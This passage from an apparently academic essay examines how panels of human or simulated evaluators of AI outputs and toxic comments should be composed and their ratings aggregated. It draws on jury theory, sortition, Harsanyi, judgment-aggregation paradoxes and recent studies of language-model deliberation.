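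Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the harm by allowing only reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism, and then matching the population's distribution over those answers. In the town, ruling out 0 as unreasonable leaves only the travellers' 4, so the model always gives the impartial rating. But the decision about what is reasonable fully determines that result, so matching the distribution adds nothing.

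That decision can also go wrong. They mention requiring a minimum level of public support, but a 10% minimum would exclude the travellers' answer. The restriction is more useful when several answers are defensible and the developer wants to exclude a few extreme ones. Even then, someone needs a standard of reasonableness that doesn't come from counting opinions.

A defender of distributional pluralism can reply that the method is meant to describe a population's opinions, and that judging them is a separate step. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for purposes such as simulating populations and trying out surveys, and say it is not always desirable. A researcher studying prejudice against travellers, for example, would want a model to reproduce that prejudice accurately, not correct it.

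This is a good defence of the method as a research tool, but it works less well for a chatbot that answers the public. "In this town, 95% of people see nothing wrong with the comment" is a true description, but a chatbot that tells 95 users out of 100 "There is nothing wrong with the comment" is making a judgment, and no separate step follows. Asking a model to state the percentages, as Özkan does, separates description from judgment more clearly than letting it answer at random in the right proportions.

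If the platform does take the separate step, it will need more than the percentages. When 95% of residents give a rating of 0, they may believe that travellers are thieves, or they may know that the innkeeper was joking with a friend. An impartial judge would treat these cases differently, but the distribution is the same in both.

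## Choosing who sits on the panel

A platform that collects several groups' judgments of a comment has to decide how much each group counts. It can seat groups in proportion to their share of the population, give each group the same number of seats, favour the people the comment is about, choose people who judge well, or draw names at random. These rules can produce opposite verdicts even when every prediction of how a panel member would judge the comment is correct.

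### Three compositions for one joke

Suppose group A makes up 60% of a platform's users, group B 25% and group C 15%. Someone posts a joke about group C. The mean rating is 0.6 in group A, 1.1 in B and 1.3 in C, and the joke counts as toxic if the panel's mean is above 1.

| Composition | Weights of A, B and C | Panel's mean | Verdict | Say of one C member compared with one A member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
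| Population shares | 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.83 | Not toxic | Equal |
| Equal seats | One-third each | 1.00 | Not toxic | 4 times |
| Half the seats for C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 1.075 | Toxic | 8 times |

The first mean is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 1.3 = 0.83. The last column compares each group's weight with its size. With equal seats, for example, group C has a third of the weight but only 15% of the people.

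### Population shares and equal seats

Allocating panel seats by population share gives every person the same say, but whether that is the right aim depends on the panel's purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play when developers train a chatbot on human preferences: extending the developers' own judgments to new cases, providing evidence, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. If a developer wants evidence of what a community thinks, sampling its groups in proportion to their size is the obvious method.

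The main objection is that a small group, like the travellers in the innkeeper's town, can almost never prevail. If all of group C rated a comment 4 and everyone else rated it 0, the mean would be only 0.6.

Giving each group equal seats lets small groups have more influence than they would with proportional seats. A computer simulation in *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for equal seats. Each simulated case had 100 reasons of varying strength for or against guilt, and a verdict was correct if it matched the balance of all 100. Twelve jurors of two kinds started with 15 reasons each and took turns sharing one with the rest. When one kind started with only reasons for guilt and the other with only reasons for innocence, juries with equal numbers of both did best. If either kind had less than a quarter of the seats, the jury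 did no better than chance.

But the benefit came from sharing reasons. If a panel just averages ratings, a reason known only to group C can change only that group's ratings. The simulation also assumed that every case had a correct verdict, which is in doubt when people disagree about values.

The result of giving groups equal seats also depends on how the designer divides people into groups. If the designer split group C into younger and older members, with a mean rating of 1.3 in each half, four equal groups would give the joke a rating of 1.075, which would classify it as toxic. Splitting group A instead would lower the rating to 0.9. In *Second-Order Diversity Revisited*, law professor Jeffrey Abramson reports a similar objection to quotas on legal juries, that people differ in too many ways for anyone to work out which groups need seats.

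### Seats for affected people and experts

Gordon and colleagues suggest that a toxicity panel might give a central place to women and Black people because they are common targets of online harassment. One reason is that targets may recognise harms that others miss. Coyne points out that this argument calls for diversity rather than proportional representation, since the panel needs someone who can recognise each kind of harm. In another of Grim and colleagues' experiments, one kind of juror knew much stronger evidence than the other. Giving these jurors a quarter of the seats was enough to raise the jury's success rate to the best level in the earlier experiments, but closer cases required a larger share.

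But people affected by a comment also have a stake in the verdict. Hume's judge had to set aside his own interest, and this rule gives extra weight to the people who may find that hardest. The person who posted the joke is affected too, since the platform might remove it. A designer who gives extra seats to the joke's targets and none to people like its author has decided, before the panel votes, that being mocked matters more than being silenced, which may well be right.

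Choosing experts makes most sense when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends screening evaluators for competence and weighting their feedback by reliability. Coyne thinks this approach is inappropriate when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard can settle the matter.

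Someone must also decide what counts as competence. When OpenAI researchers recruited annotators for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff. Coyne considers this consistent with their stated aim of aligning the model with their own preferences. On a panel presented as impartial, the same test would exclude the people most likely to notice the researchers' partiality.

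### Random selection and Gerken's varied juries

With random selection, nobody picks the individual members, and everyone in the pool can have the same chance of a seat. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority over the public, but that a randomly chosen, representative group might have some, as a "mini-legislature". The developer would also have to agree to respect its decisions.

The drawback of choosing jurors at random is that the verdict depends partly on who is drawn. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, as in the jury learning example, about 29% of random 12-person juries would find the joke toxic, even though the population's mean rating is 0.83. With 145-person juries, about 2.5% would.

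American courts accept this kind of luck. Diamond and Hans (2023) explain in *Fair Juries* that since *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975) the Supreme Court has required courts to draw jurors from a fair cross-section of the community. But according to Abramson, the Court has refused to require each jury to mirror the community.

The legal scholar Heather Gerken argued in 2005 that it is good for randomly selected juries to vary in their makeup. Her example is a state where 35% of people are Black and 65% are white. If every jury matched the population, Black jurors would always have about four of the 12 seats, enough to influence the others but seldom to control the verdict. With random selection, they have two seats or fewer on about 15% of juries and a majority on about 8%. Gerken calls this variation among juries second-order diversity. It means that each group sometimes has control, and members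 of the majority sometimes learn what it is like to be outnumbered.

Jury learning removes this variation by drawing 100 juries and taking the median. A platform could restore it by drawing a single jury for each comment, but this would do little for a small group. Group C, with 15% of the population, would have a majority on only about one in 1,500 random 12-person juries. The platform would also treat identical comments differently.

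Abramson objects that Gerken defends the jury system as a whole without giving anyone a reason to accept the verdict of their own jury. He prefers a mix of outlooks within each jury, because members can then correct each other as they deliberate. Courts have called the result "diffused impartiality".

Diamond and Hans describe an experiment by Samuel Sommers that offers some evidence for this effect. It compared all-white mock juries with juries of four white and two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated longer and more accurately, and their white jurors made fewer factual mistakes than those on all-white juries. A jury's composition changed how its members judged, which can't happen on a simulated panel if each evaluator's rating stays the same regardless of who else is on the panel. The case for mixed legal juries therefore supports mixed simulated panels only in part.

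### Sortition with preference data

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by a lottery with quotas, a method called sortition. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* statement proposes basing AI governance on sortition, deliberation and participation. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition, without deliberation, to preferences that people had already recorded.

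Their data came from PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot answers and facts about those people. They set up a lottery to choose among possible panels of 145 members. Each panel had to match the US adult population to within 10% on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. For example, a group that makes up 15% of the population would need 20 to 23 members. The lottery made the smallest chance any person had of being selected as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

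The researchers used the lottery to train versions of Meta's Llama model in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and discards everyone else's preferences. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone's preferences but weights each person by π_i, their chance of selection. If *L*_i is the model's average training error on person *i*'s preferences, the Soft Panel error is

(1/145) Σ π_i *L*_i,

which is also the average Hard Panel error over all the panels the lottery might draw.

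To test the models, the researchers used 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the principles and ranked the models' answers. For the largest Llama model, the Hard Panel version beat the version trained on everyone's preferences 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel version did so 52.0% of the time.

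Quotas alone can't explain why the Hard Panel did so much better than the Soft Panel, because both methods aim at the same composition. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel for the main comparison, so they may have been lucky with its members. Both methods also weighted people equally, whereas the comparison model seems to have learned more from people who had recorded more preferences. Part of the improvement over that model could have come from equal weighting. The later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, added a second dataset and found that the benefits depended on the data. The Soft Panel was more competitive when the Hard Panel had to discard a lot of better data.

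Sortition selects panel members by lottery, but people still choose the quotas. Sana and colleagues call these "imperfect proxies for values". Their quotas also controlled each characteristic separately, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of older people but too few older women.

### Verdicts that survive every composition

Sometimes the panel's composition makes no difference to the verdict. If the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the panel's mean always lies between the lowest and highest group means. The comment is therefore classed as toxic under every composition if all the group means are above 1, and under none if they are all 1 or less.

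When some group means fall above the threshold and others fall below it, panels drawn entirely from different groups can reach opposite verdicts. So under the mean rule, the verdict is the same for every panel composition exactly when all the group means fall on the same side of the threshold.

A designer might object that nobody would fill a panel from a single group. But guaranteeing every group a minimum share does not settle the verdict on the joke. If each group gets at least a share *m* and group C gets all the rest, the mean is

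0.6*m* + 1.1*m* + 1.3(1 − 2*m*) = 1.3 − 0.9*m*,

which is above 1 for any *m* below one-third. If group A gets the rest instead, the mean is 0.6 + 1.2*m*, which is below 1 for the same values. Any guarantee short of complete equality leaves both verdicts possible.

### The chosen-sample objection

A designer who chooses a panel's members decides whose judgment counts. If different members would produce a different verdict, that decision partly determines the verdict. The verdict can then be impartial only if the members were chosen impartially, and combining their ratings can't make the choice impartial.

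If the designer asks a second panel to choose the first, somebody still has to choose the second panel, and that choice can determine the result. If each group votes for the composition that suits it best, group A will win on a second panel weighted by population, and group C could win on one where it holds most of the seats.

The regress can stop if people who disagree about comments agree on a rule for choosing the panel that judges them. Groups A, B and C might all accept the same rule if they had to choose it before knowing which comments would come up. Every possible second panel would then choose that rule, so it would not matter who sat on the second panel. Such agreement would be a good reason to use the rule, but designers can't assume it exists.

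**Publishing the choice.** One reply is to publish the panel's composition so that people can object to it, as Gordon and colleagues also recommend. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) treats annotator selection as a decision that outsiders should be able to examine, including annotators' backgrounds, their pay and the use of AI in their place. Publication would let members of group C see that they had 15% of the weight, but it would not make that weight fair. A company could also publish the composition and still engage in what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", by presenting annotators as independent while keeping control of the process.

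A stronger reply is to find a rule that nobody affected has good reason to reject. Members of group A can complain that equal seats give each of them a quarter of the say of a member of group C, and members of group C can complain that they would be ignored under population weights even if they all gave the maximum rating. Coyne's proposal to use different procedures for different kinds of question helps. Group C's members are the best source on how much the joke hurts them, so a panel on that question could consist entirely of them. The decision whether to remove the joke concerns all the platform's users, so they have a claim to be represented in it.

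This reply addresses the objection by giving reasons for the panel's composition that don't depend on its verdict. But the designer has to weigh the groups' complaints fairly before the panel exists, which is much of what the panel was supposed to do.

A platform could report how many panel compositions produce each verdict instead of choosing one composition. There are 91 ways to divide 12 seats among three groups, and 49 of them (54%) produce a toxic verdict on the joke. Not all 91 are defensible, since some leave a group out. If a larger group must always have at least as many seats as a smaller one, 19 compositions remain, and none produces a toxic verdict. If smaller groups must instead have at least as many seats as larger ones, 19 also remain, and 18 produce a toxic verdict. The percentage therefore depends almost entirely on which compositions the designer considers defensible.

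The report is still useful as a warning. If every panel composition gives the same verdict, the platform can stop debating who should sit on the panel. If the verdicts differ, it can send the comment to people who will discuss it, or at least tell users that the verdict depends on a disputed choice. But matching verdicts show only that the groups on the list agree, and the list may leave out some groups.

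### Closed and open impartiality

Sen calls impartiality closed when a procedure considers only the members of a fixed group, such as the citizens of one country. Open impartiality also considers the perspectives of people outside the group. Either kind of procedure can treat all the group's members equally.

Sen's main target was Rawls, whose choosers don't know their own place in society. This stops them from favouring themselves, but Sen argued that it can't remove a prejudice the whole society shares, a problem he called procedural parochialism. He took an example from Smith, who wrote that the ancient Greeks had come to accept the killing of newborn children because it was an established custom. Another problem, which Sen called exclusionary neglect, occurs when a group ignores the interests of outsiders affected by its decisions.

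Bréban and Gilardone (2020) report that some scholars consider Sen's reading of Smith unfaithful. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) argues, against Sen, that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality. The distinction between open and closed impartiality is useful for panels even if Sen is wrong about Smith and Rawls.

In the innkeeper's town, a panel of residents has both problems. The residents share a false belief about travellers, and their verdict affects travellers, who have no seats. Seating travellers addresses the neglect. The designer could address the parochialism by also seating people from a distant town who have no stake in the matter and have never heard that travellers steal. They might have prejudices of their own, but they would probably not share this one.

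Averaging the ratings makes poor use of these outsiders, though. If the travellers and the distant townspeople all rate the comment 4 and the residents rate it 0, the outsiders need more than a quarter of the weight to bring the mean above 1. On a 12-person panel, three outsiders would give a mean of exactly 1, and the comment would stay up. Sen valued outside views because they can expose a mistake. A single outsider might do that by asking the residents for evidence of theft, but on the panel their rating would raise the mean by 0.33 whether or not they had a good reason for it.

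### People the data leaves out

A designer who wants an open panel may not have the data for one. Sana and colleagues considered only people who had recorded preferences in PRISM. They set no quotas for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say" about a characteristic, because those answers were too few or too ambiguous to match. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

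Jury pools have similar gaps, even though courts can summon people. Diamond and Hans identify incomplete source lists, legal exemptions, excuses for hardship, and people who don't respond to a summons. Their remedies include combining several lists, updating them every year, and following up with people who don't reply. A developer with a finished dataset can't go back to the people it missed.

### Simulating a group or consulting it

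A simulated persona could stand in for a group missing from the panel, but without real ratings from that group, nobody could check the persona's accuracy. In a 1972 case that Grim and colleagues quote, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that excluding a group from juries removes a range of experience that is "unknown and perhaps unknowable". If he was right, a developer could not even list the experiences the persona should reflect.

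A simulation that predicted every traveller's rating exactly would give the platform all the information that a survey with the same question could provide. But people who are consulted can also reject the question. Travellers might object that toxicity ratings don't address their main problem, and that they need a way to report innkeepers who refuse them rooms. The platform could not learn this from a model that only predicts ratings, although one that conversed freely might produce the same objection.

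Consultation can also give authority to a decision. On Coyne's account, representatives have authority because of who they are, regardless of what they say. A prediction of what travellers would say might be good evidence of their views, but travellers have not authorised anyone to use it in their place. In the same way, a perfect prediction of an election would not entitle the predicted winner to take office.

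Simulation could still be used, since no platform could consult travellers about every comment. A platform could ask a group of them to judge a few hundred comments, discuss the difficult ones and decide whether they accept a model as their representative. The model could then extend their judgments to new comments, and the travellers could check its work and withdraw their consent. Coyne describes something similar in Collective Constitutional AI, where a representative group of people writes principles and a model applies them.

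### Coverage as a premise

The coverage premise is easiest to meet when all the relevant groups fall on the same side of the threshold for a comment. The weights then don't affect the verdict, so designers don't have to justify them and only have to include everyone relevant. That is already difficult with existing data, and a closed panel that leaves out the people it harms can still pass every stability test.

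None of the five rules is enough to justify its own weights for comments that divide the groups. Population shares are reasonable for measuring public opinion, and extra seats for the people affected are reasonable for finding out about harm. A designer could defend either to everyone by explaining what the panel is for, so the premise can hold in particular cases. But the defence depends on an argument about whose interests are at stake and what each group can know, and someone has to judge that argument impartially before the panel is chosen.

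## Rules for combining verdicts

Once a platform has decided who sits on its panel, it still needs a rule for turning their ratings into one verdict. Suppose five evaluators rate a joke about travellers 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4, and the joke counts as toxic if the panel's rating is above 1. Four common aggregation rules split evenly over it:

| Rule | Result | Verdict | What the rule needs from the ratings |
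|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 votes to 2 | Not toxic | A yes or no from each evaluator |
| Median (the middle rating) | 0 | Not toxic | A shared order from low to high |
| Mean | 1.4 | Toxic | A shared order with equal steps |
| Highest rating | 4 | Toxic | A shared order from low to high |

With an odd number of evaluators, the median and a majority vote always give the same verdict, because the middle rating is above 1 exactly when most of the ratings are. Jury learning's median of means should be grouped with the mean, since each jury's rating is a mean.

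### Strong objections and absurd guesses

A majority vote ignores how strongly people object. If the last two evaluators had both answered 2, the vote would be the same, but the mean would fall to 0.8 and the joke would stay up. The mean lets two strong objections outweigh three people who see nothing wrong, so it relies on the scores to measure how strongly each person objects.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) explains that averaging makes sense only if the distances between the numbers are not arbitrary. Temperatures can be averaged, because averaging in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same result as converting first. Toxicity ratings may be more like exam grades, which have an order but no fixed distances. Suppose each step above 1 is half as large as the step from 0 to 1. The 3 then becomes 2 and the 4 becomes 2.5. The median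 is still 0, but the mean is now 0.9, so the joke stays up.

Dietrich and List think the median performs better overall than the mean, partly because absurd answers have little effect on it. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported about 800 people's guesses of the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of a million pounds would hardly have changed the median.

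The median is also harder to manipulate. If five people's honest ratings are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3, the mean is exactly 1 and the comment stays up. The person who gave the 3 can get the comment removed by claiming a 4, but can't raise the median above 0 by exaggerating. A simulated evaluator has no motive to exaggerate, but it will do so if the annotators whose ratings it was trained on did.

The ox had a true weight, so a guess of a million pounds was a mistake. But the evaluator who rated the joke 4 may be a traveller who understood it perfectly. It is sensible to ignore extreme ratings that are slips but unfair to ignore considered objections, and the median treats both the same way.

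Taking the highest rating fully protects the evaluator most troubled by a comment, but it also gives every evaluator a veto, including those who object by mistake. If 12 evaluators all consider a comment harmless but each independently has a 12% chance of objecting by mistake, at least one will object 78% of the time. A quantile rule is a compromise. It sorts the ratings from lowest to highest and takes the one a chosen fraction of the way up. At 80%, a 12-person panel takes the tenth-lowest rating, so removing a comment requires three objections. The chance of removing the harmless comment then falls to about 17%.

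Dietrich and List cite a 2025 result by Kilinc that such a rule can beat the median when evaluators tend to err in one direction. To set a fraction that compensates, the designer has to know which way the evaluators err and by how much, and people who disagree about values usually disagree about this too.

Sometimes the outvoted evaluator has noticed something the others missed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined panels of three language models that judged whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was conflicting. In 27 cases, a panel picked a side when it should have reported a conflict. One judge had flagged the conflict in 13 of these cases, but the other two outvoted it. In the remaining 14, all three judges made the same mistake, so no rule for combining their verdicts could have fixed it.

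### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for averaging that starts from impartiality. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he considered how a rational person would choose for a society if they had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. Suppose there are *n* people, and *U*_i(*x*) is the utility that person *i* would get from option *x* (roughly, how good the option is for them). The chooser faces a lottery with *n* equally likely outcomes, and its expected utility is

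(1/*n*) Σ *U*_i(*x*).

On the standard theory of choice under risk, a rational chooser picks the option with the highest expected utility. If the chooser is equally likely to be anyone in the society, that is the option with the highest "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society". *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* adds that, on this view, these equal chances would make it irrational to weight people's utilities unequally.

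Rawls's choosers don't know their own place either, but Rawls thought they would protect whoever ends up worst off, which is closer in spirit to taking the highest rating. The choice of rule therefore depends on how cautious the chooser should be, as well as on their not knowing who they will be.

If Harsanyi is right, a mean could have the authority the fourth premise requires. But he averages utilities, and a toxicity rating differs from a utility in at least two ways.

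Utilities in his argument share a scale, so a loss of 3 is equally bad whoever suffers it, but one annotator may give a 3 where another would give a 1 for the same thing. A developer could correct for this by rescaling each person's ratings to have the same average and spread. That would remove differences between strict and lenient raters, but also real ones. If a traveller gives high ratings because people often insult travellers, rescaling would lower those ratings as if the traveller were merely strict.

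A rating is also an opinion about a comment, while a utility measures how an outcome affects the person whose utility it is. Suppose the joke hurts one traveller on a panel of five and affects nobody else. Harsanyi's chooser counts this hurt once. In a mean of ratings, the weight of the hurt depends on how many of the others care about it. If all four sympathise and, like the traveller, rate the joke 4, the mean is 4. If they are prejudiced and rate it 0, the mean is 0.8 and the joke stays up.

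The toxicity scale also stops at 0, so raters can't use it to show how much they like a comment. Suppose that, compared with removing the joke, leaving it up lowers the utility of the two people who object by 3 and 4 units. If each of the other three gains 1 unit, the average effect is (3 − 7)/5 = −0.8, and Harsanyi's chooser removes the joke. If each gains 3, the average is (9 − 7)/5 = 0.4, and the chooser leaves it up. The ratings could be 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4 in both cases.

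A platform could come closer to Harsanyi's mean by asking people how much a comment would bother them and how much they would mind its removal. But it would then have to count the enjoyment that prejudiced residents get from mocking travellers, and many people would not want an impartial judge to do that.

### Reasons that contradict the verdict

Users whose comments a platform removes often want to know why. Suppose the platform's policy is to remove a reply if it is aimed at a person and is also hostile. Three evaluators consider "You're being ridiculous":

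| | Aimed at the person? | Hostile? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second evaluator | Yes | No | No |
| Third evaluator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The second evaluator thinks the reply is friendly teasing, and the third thinks it is a harsh comment on an argument. Each applies the policy correctly. Yet the majority holds that the reply is aimed at the person, that it is hostile, and that it should stay up, which contradicts the policy all three accept.

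This is a discursive dilemma. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the idea to a paradox that Kornhauser and Sager had found in legal decisions. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), proved that it is an instance of a general problem, and Dietrich and List have extended the result to ratings and other numbers. They list six conditions for a good rule:

- it accepts any consistent judgments from the evaluators;
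- it always produces consistent judgments itself;
- it treats the evaluators equally;
- it favours neither side when the panel divides between two sets of answers;
- it settles each question using only the answers to that question;
- it keeps its result when another evaluator comes round to that result.

No rule can meet all six when three or more questions depend on each other as they do here. Medians can also contradict each other. In one of the paper's examples, three experts estimate output per worker, the number of workers, and GDP, which is the product of the first two. The medians for the first two imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion.

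The platform could take a vote on the two reasons and derive the verdict from them. It would then remove the reply and have a coherent explanation, but two of the three evaluators wanted to keep it, and the outcome also depends on which questions the platform treats as reasons. If it took a vote only on removal, it would keep the reply but have no shared explanation, since the two evaluators in the majority disagree about both reasons. Adopting the consistent set of answers that differs least from everyone's doesn't help here, because the three evaluators' own sets tie.

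A panel can avoid the contradiction if its overall score is a fixed weighted sum of the scores for each reason, because the mean of the sums equals the sum of the means. But then a very hostile reply could count as toxic even if it isn't aimed at anybody, so the platform would have changed its policy to fit its rule for combining verdicts.

A person who judges a case alone can adjust their answers to make them consistent, and people expect an impartial judge to do the same. When a platform publishes a panel's decision as if one judge had written it, the explanation may describe reasoning that no evaluator followed.

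### Learning the rule from examples

Some developers train a program to combine judgments instead of choosing a formula. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten language-model judges, each of which scores a chatbot's answer on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. An aggregator learns to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. One version learns a curve *g*_j for each judge and adds up the results:

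rating = Σ *g*_j(*s*_j),

where *s*_j is judge *j*'s score. A curve can compensate for a judge that rarely gives low scores, for example. The other version is a small neural network, which can also learn how scores interact.

Both versions need examples of correct ratings to learn from. The researchers got these from 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each of 2,000 answers, they picked one persona at random and treated its rating as correct. The network explained 57.8% of the variance in these ratings and the sum of curves 57.5%. The plain mean of the ten judges explained 49.8%, and the best single judge 35.3%. A method that only rescaled its input by linear regression reached 54.4%, so more than half of the improvement over the plain mean didn't require a complicated rule.

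Distorting the judges' scales reduced the plain mean's performance by up to 40% but had little effect on the learned aggregators. Learning can therefore partly solve the problem of making judges' scales comparable, as long as there is an agreed target to calibrate the judges against.

The target is also the method's main weakness. When Sprejer and colleagues used the average of all 14 personas as the correct rating, the sum of curves predicted 69.5% of the variance. They take this as a sign that conflicting preferences had limited the earlier result. But averaging the personas is also an aggregation rule, which they chose before training. The aggregator also learned to give the harmlessness judge very little influence, which they call a safety concern. Since no humans rated the answers, the study doesn't show how well the method would predict human judgments.

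Another approach is to let a judge pick the best contribution. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) gave 42 tasks to a varied team of language models and changed only the way of combining their answers. The team's win rate against a single model was 0.810 when judges chose the best answer, 0.496 with a majority vote, and 0.179 when a model merged all the answers into one. These results are partly circular, because the same kind of judging selected the answers and measured their quality. Independent judges confirmed the direction of the results but reduced the win rates by 53% to 67%. If a panel judging contested comments used this approach, it would also reintroduce the partiality of a single judge, which the panel was supposed to remove.

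### Panels whose members influence each other

The evaluators in these systems never learn what the others think, but in *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a panel whose members read each other's ratings and can revise their own. The panel rates screenshots of web pages and apps that language models have designed, from 1 to 5 on qualities such as usability and trust.

Each panel has five personas from a pool of 1,000, including one similar pair and one dissimilar pair. A persona has personality traits and a stock of earlier answers about the qualities it will rate, and its ratings must be consistent with those answers. After rating a screenshot alone, it sees the other four ratings and the reasons for them. The prompt tells agreeable and anxious personas to be easier to persuade, and tells every persona to consider only arguments that bear on its own concerns. The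 program then takes a weighted mean, with weights proportional to

1 + 0.5*e*_i + 0.5*r*_i.

Here *e*_i measures the persona's expertise and *r*_i measures how well it represents the intended users. Both lie between 0 and 1, so no persona can count more than twice as much as another.

The researchers compared the results with the average of five people's ratings for each of 7,000 screenshots. A single judgment from the same model correlated with the human average at 0.716, and the full panel's rating at 0.922. Versions in between show where the improvement came from:

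| Method | Correlation with the human average |
|---|---|
| One judgment, no persona | 0.716 |
| Average of five differently worded prompts, no persona | 0.789 |
| Five personas without earlier answers | 0.811 |
| Five personas with earlier answers | 0.891 |
| The same, with exchange and weighting | 0.922 |

Personas without earlier answers did only slightly better than rewording the prompt. Exchange and weighting together added 0.031, but the study did not test them separately.

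Disagreement within the panels fell by about half during the discussion, and 42.6% of panels ended in complete agreement. Wu, Luo and colleagues take this partial convergence as a sign that the discussion worked as designed. Personas with more persuadable traits did change their ratings more, but they had been prompted to. The human raters never discussed the screenshots, so the correlation of 0.922 shows that the panel predicts people's average independent reaction well, but not whether the discussion corrected anything.

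### Correction or conformity

To tell whether simulated evaluators influence each other, researchers need to know what they would have done alone. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with six current models. Groups of six Korean personas, three on each side of a policy question, debated for three rounds, and between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides. When each persona could read only its own earlier remarks, five of the six models produced nearly the same average split as in the debates, so most of what looked like persuasion did not depend on hearing the other personas.

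They also simulated a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among the real panelists who took a side, support for finishing them was 59.3% before a three-day discussion and 59.2% after it. Jang and colleagues created 498 personas from participants' records, and the simulated debates ended with a majority against finishing the reactors in all six models. The simulation lacked the real panel's expert presentations and moderators, so one would not expect a perfect match. But the personas also responded strangely to arguments. In every model, an argument persuaded fewer of them when the prompt attributed it to another participant than when it gave no source. When the prompt presented the same argument as the persona's own earlier remark, 81% to 93% switched sides.

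Other studies have found that models defer too much to the group. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examined panels of three similar model judges. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, far more often than those in the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Discussion improved only panels with more varied judges. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark by Weng and colleagues, which found that models follow wrong majorities more often as the majority grows. These results may be compatible with the Korean ones, since a visible majority could sway a model that gives little weight to one participant's argument.

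*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that groups did better when members switched to a majority answer that was better than their own, and worse when they switched to one that was worse. For contested comments, though, there may be no independent way to tell whether the majority's answer is the better one.

If all the evaluators run on the same model, discussion may simply lead them back to that model's default answer. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), the majority view at the end of a discussion usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. This would help explain why Jang and colleagues' personas reached similar results whether they worked together or alone.

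*Silent Dissent* (2026) found that models that had changed their answers to match a unanimous majority still internally represented the premise behind their original answer. Similarly, Hume's builder calls the inspector a good one but still resents her. However, he changed his words after imagining how her conduct affects other people, rather than under pressure from a majority as the models did.

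Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments instead of verdicts. Their personas gave reasons on both sides and raised new ones as the debate went on. A platform's staff could read such a discussion for objections they had missed, though the study did not test whether real members of the groups would make these arguments.

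## Errors the evaluators share

Simulated evaluators often make the same mistakes, but the best-known argument for trusting a group's verdict, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that the group's members err independently.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose each voter picks the correct answer with the same probability *p*, and the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is above 0.5, a majority vote is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With *p* = 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

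If *p* is below 0.5, the theorem implies that larger panels are less likely to reach the right majority verdict. With *p* = 0.4, the majority of a 101-member panel is right only 2% of the time.

A majority vote can also become much less accurate when evaluators' errors are not independent. Suppose every evaluator misjudges the same quarter of comments because they contain slang that all of them misunderstand. On the rest, each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each evaluator is then right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.8). If all their errors were independent, a majority vote of 101 such evaluators would be right 98% of the time. Here it is right 75% of the time, and adding more evaluators cannot raise that figure.

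### Shared and individual error

The same distinction applies to ratings. The partiality *b*_i that separates evaluator *i*'s rating from the impartial rating *v* has two parts:

*b*_i = *c* + *e*_i.

The first part, *c*, is the error that all the evaluators share on this comment, and *e*_i is peculiar to one evaluator. With *k* equally weighted evaluators, the panel's mean rating is

*v* + *c* + (1/*k*) Σ *e*_i.

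The individual errors partly cancel, but *c* stays as it is. If each evaluator's errors have a variance of *V* across comments, and any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the panel's error is

*rV* + (1 − *r*)*V* / *k*.

Averaging shrinks only the last term and can't remove a constant bias, as in Amin and colleagues' formula for annotators' guesses. In the jury learning example, individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of a 12-person jury had a standard deviation of 0.29. If the individual deviations were errors with a correlation of 0.4 between jurors, the standard deviation of the mean would be 0.67, and it would still be 0.63 with a jury of 1,000.

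### The effective number of evaluators

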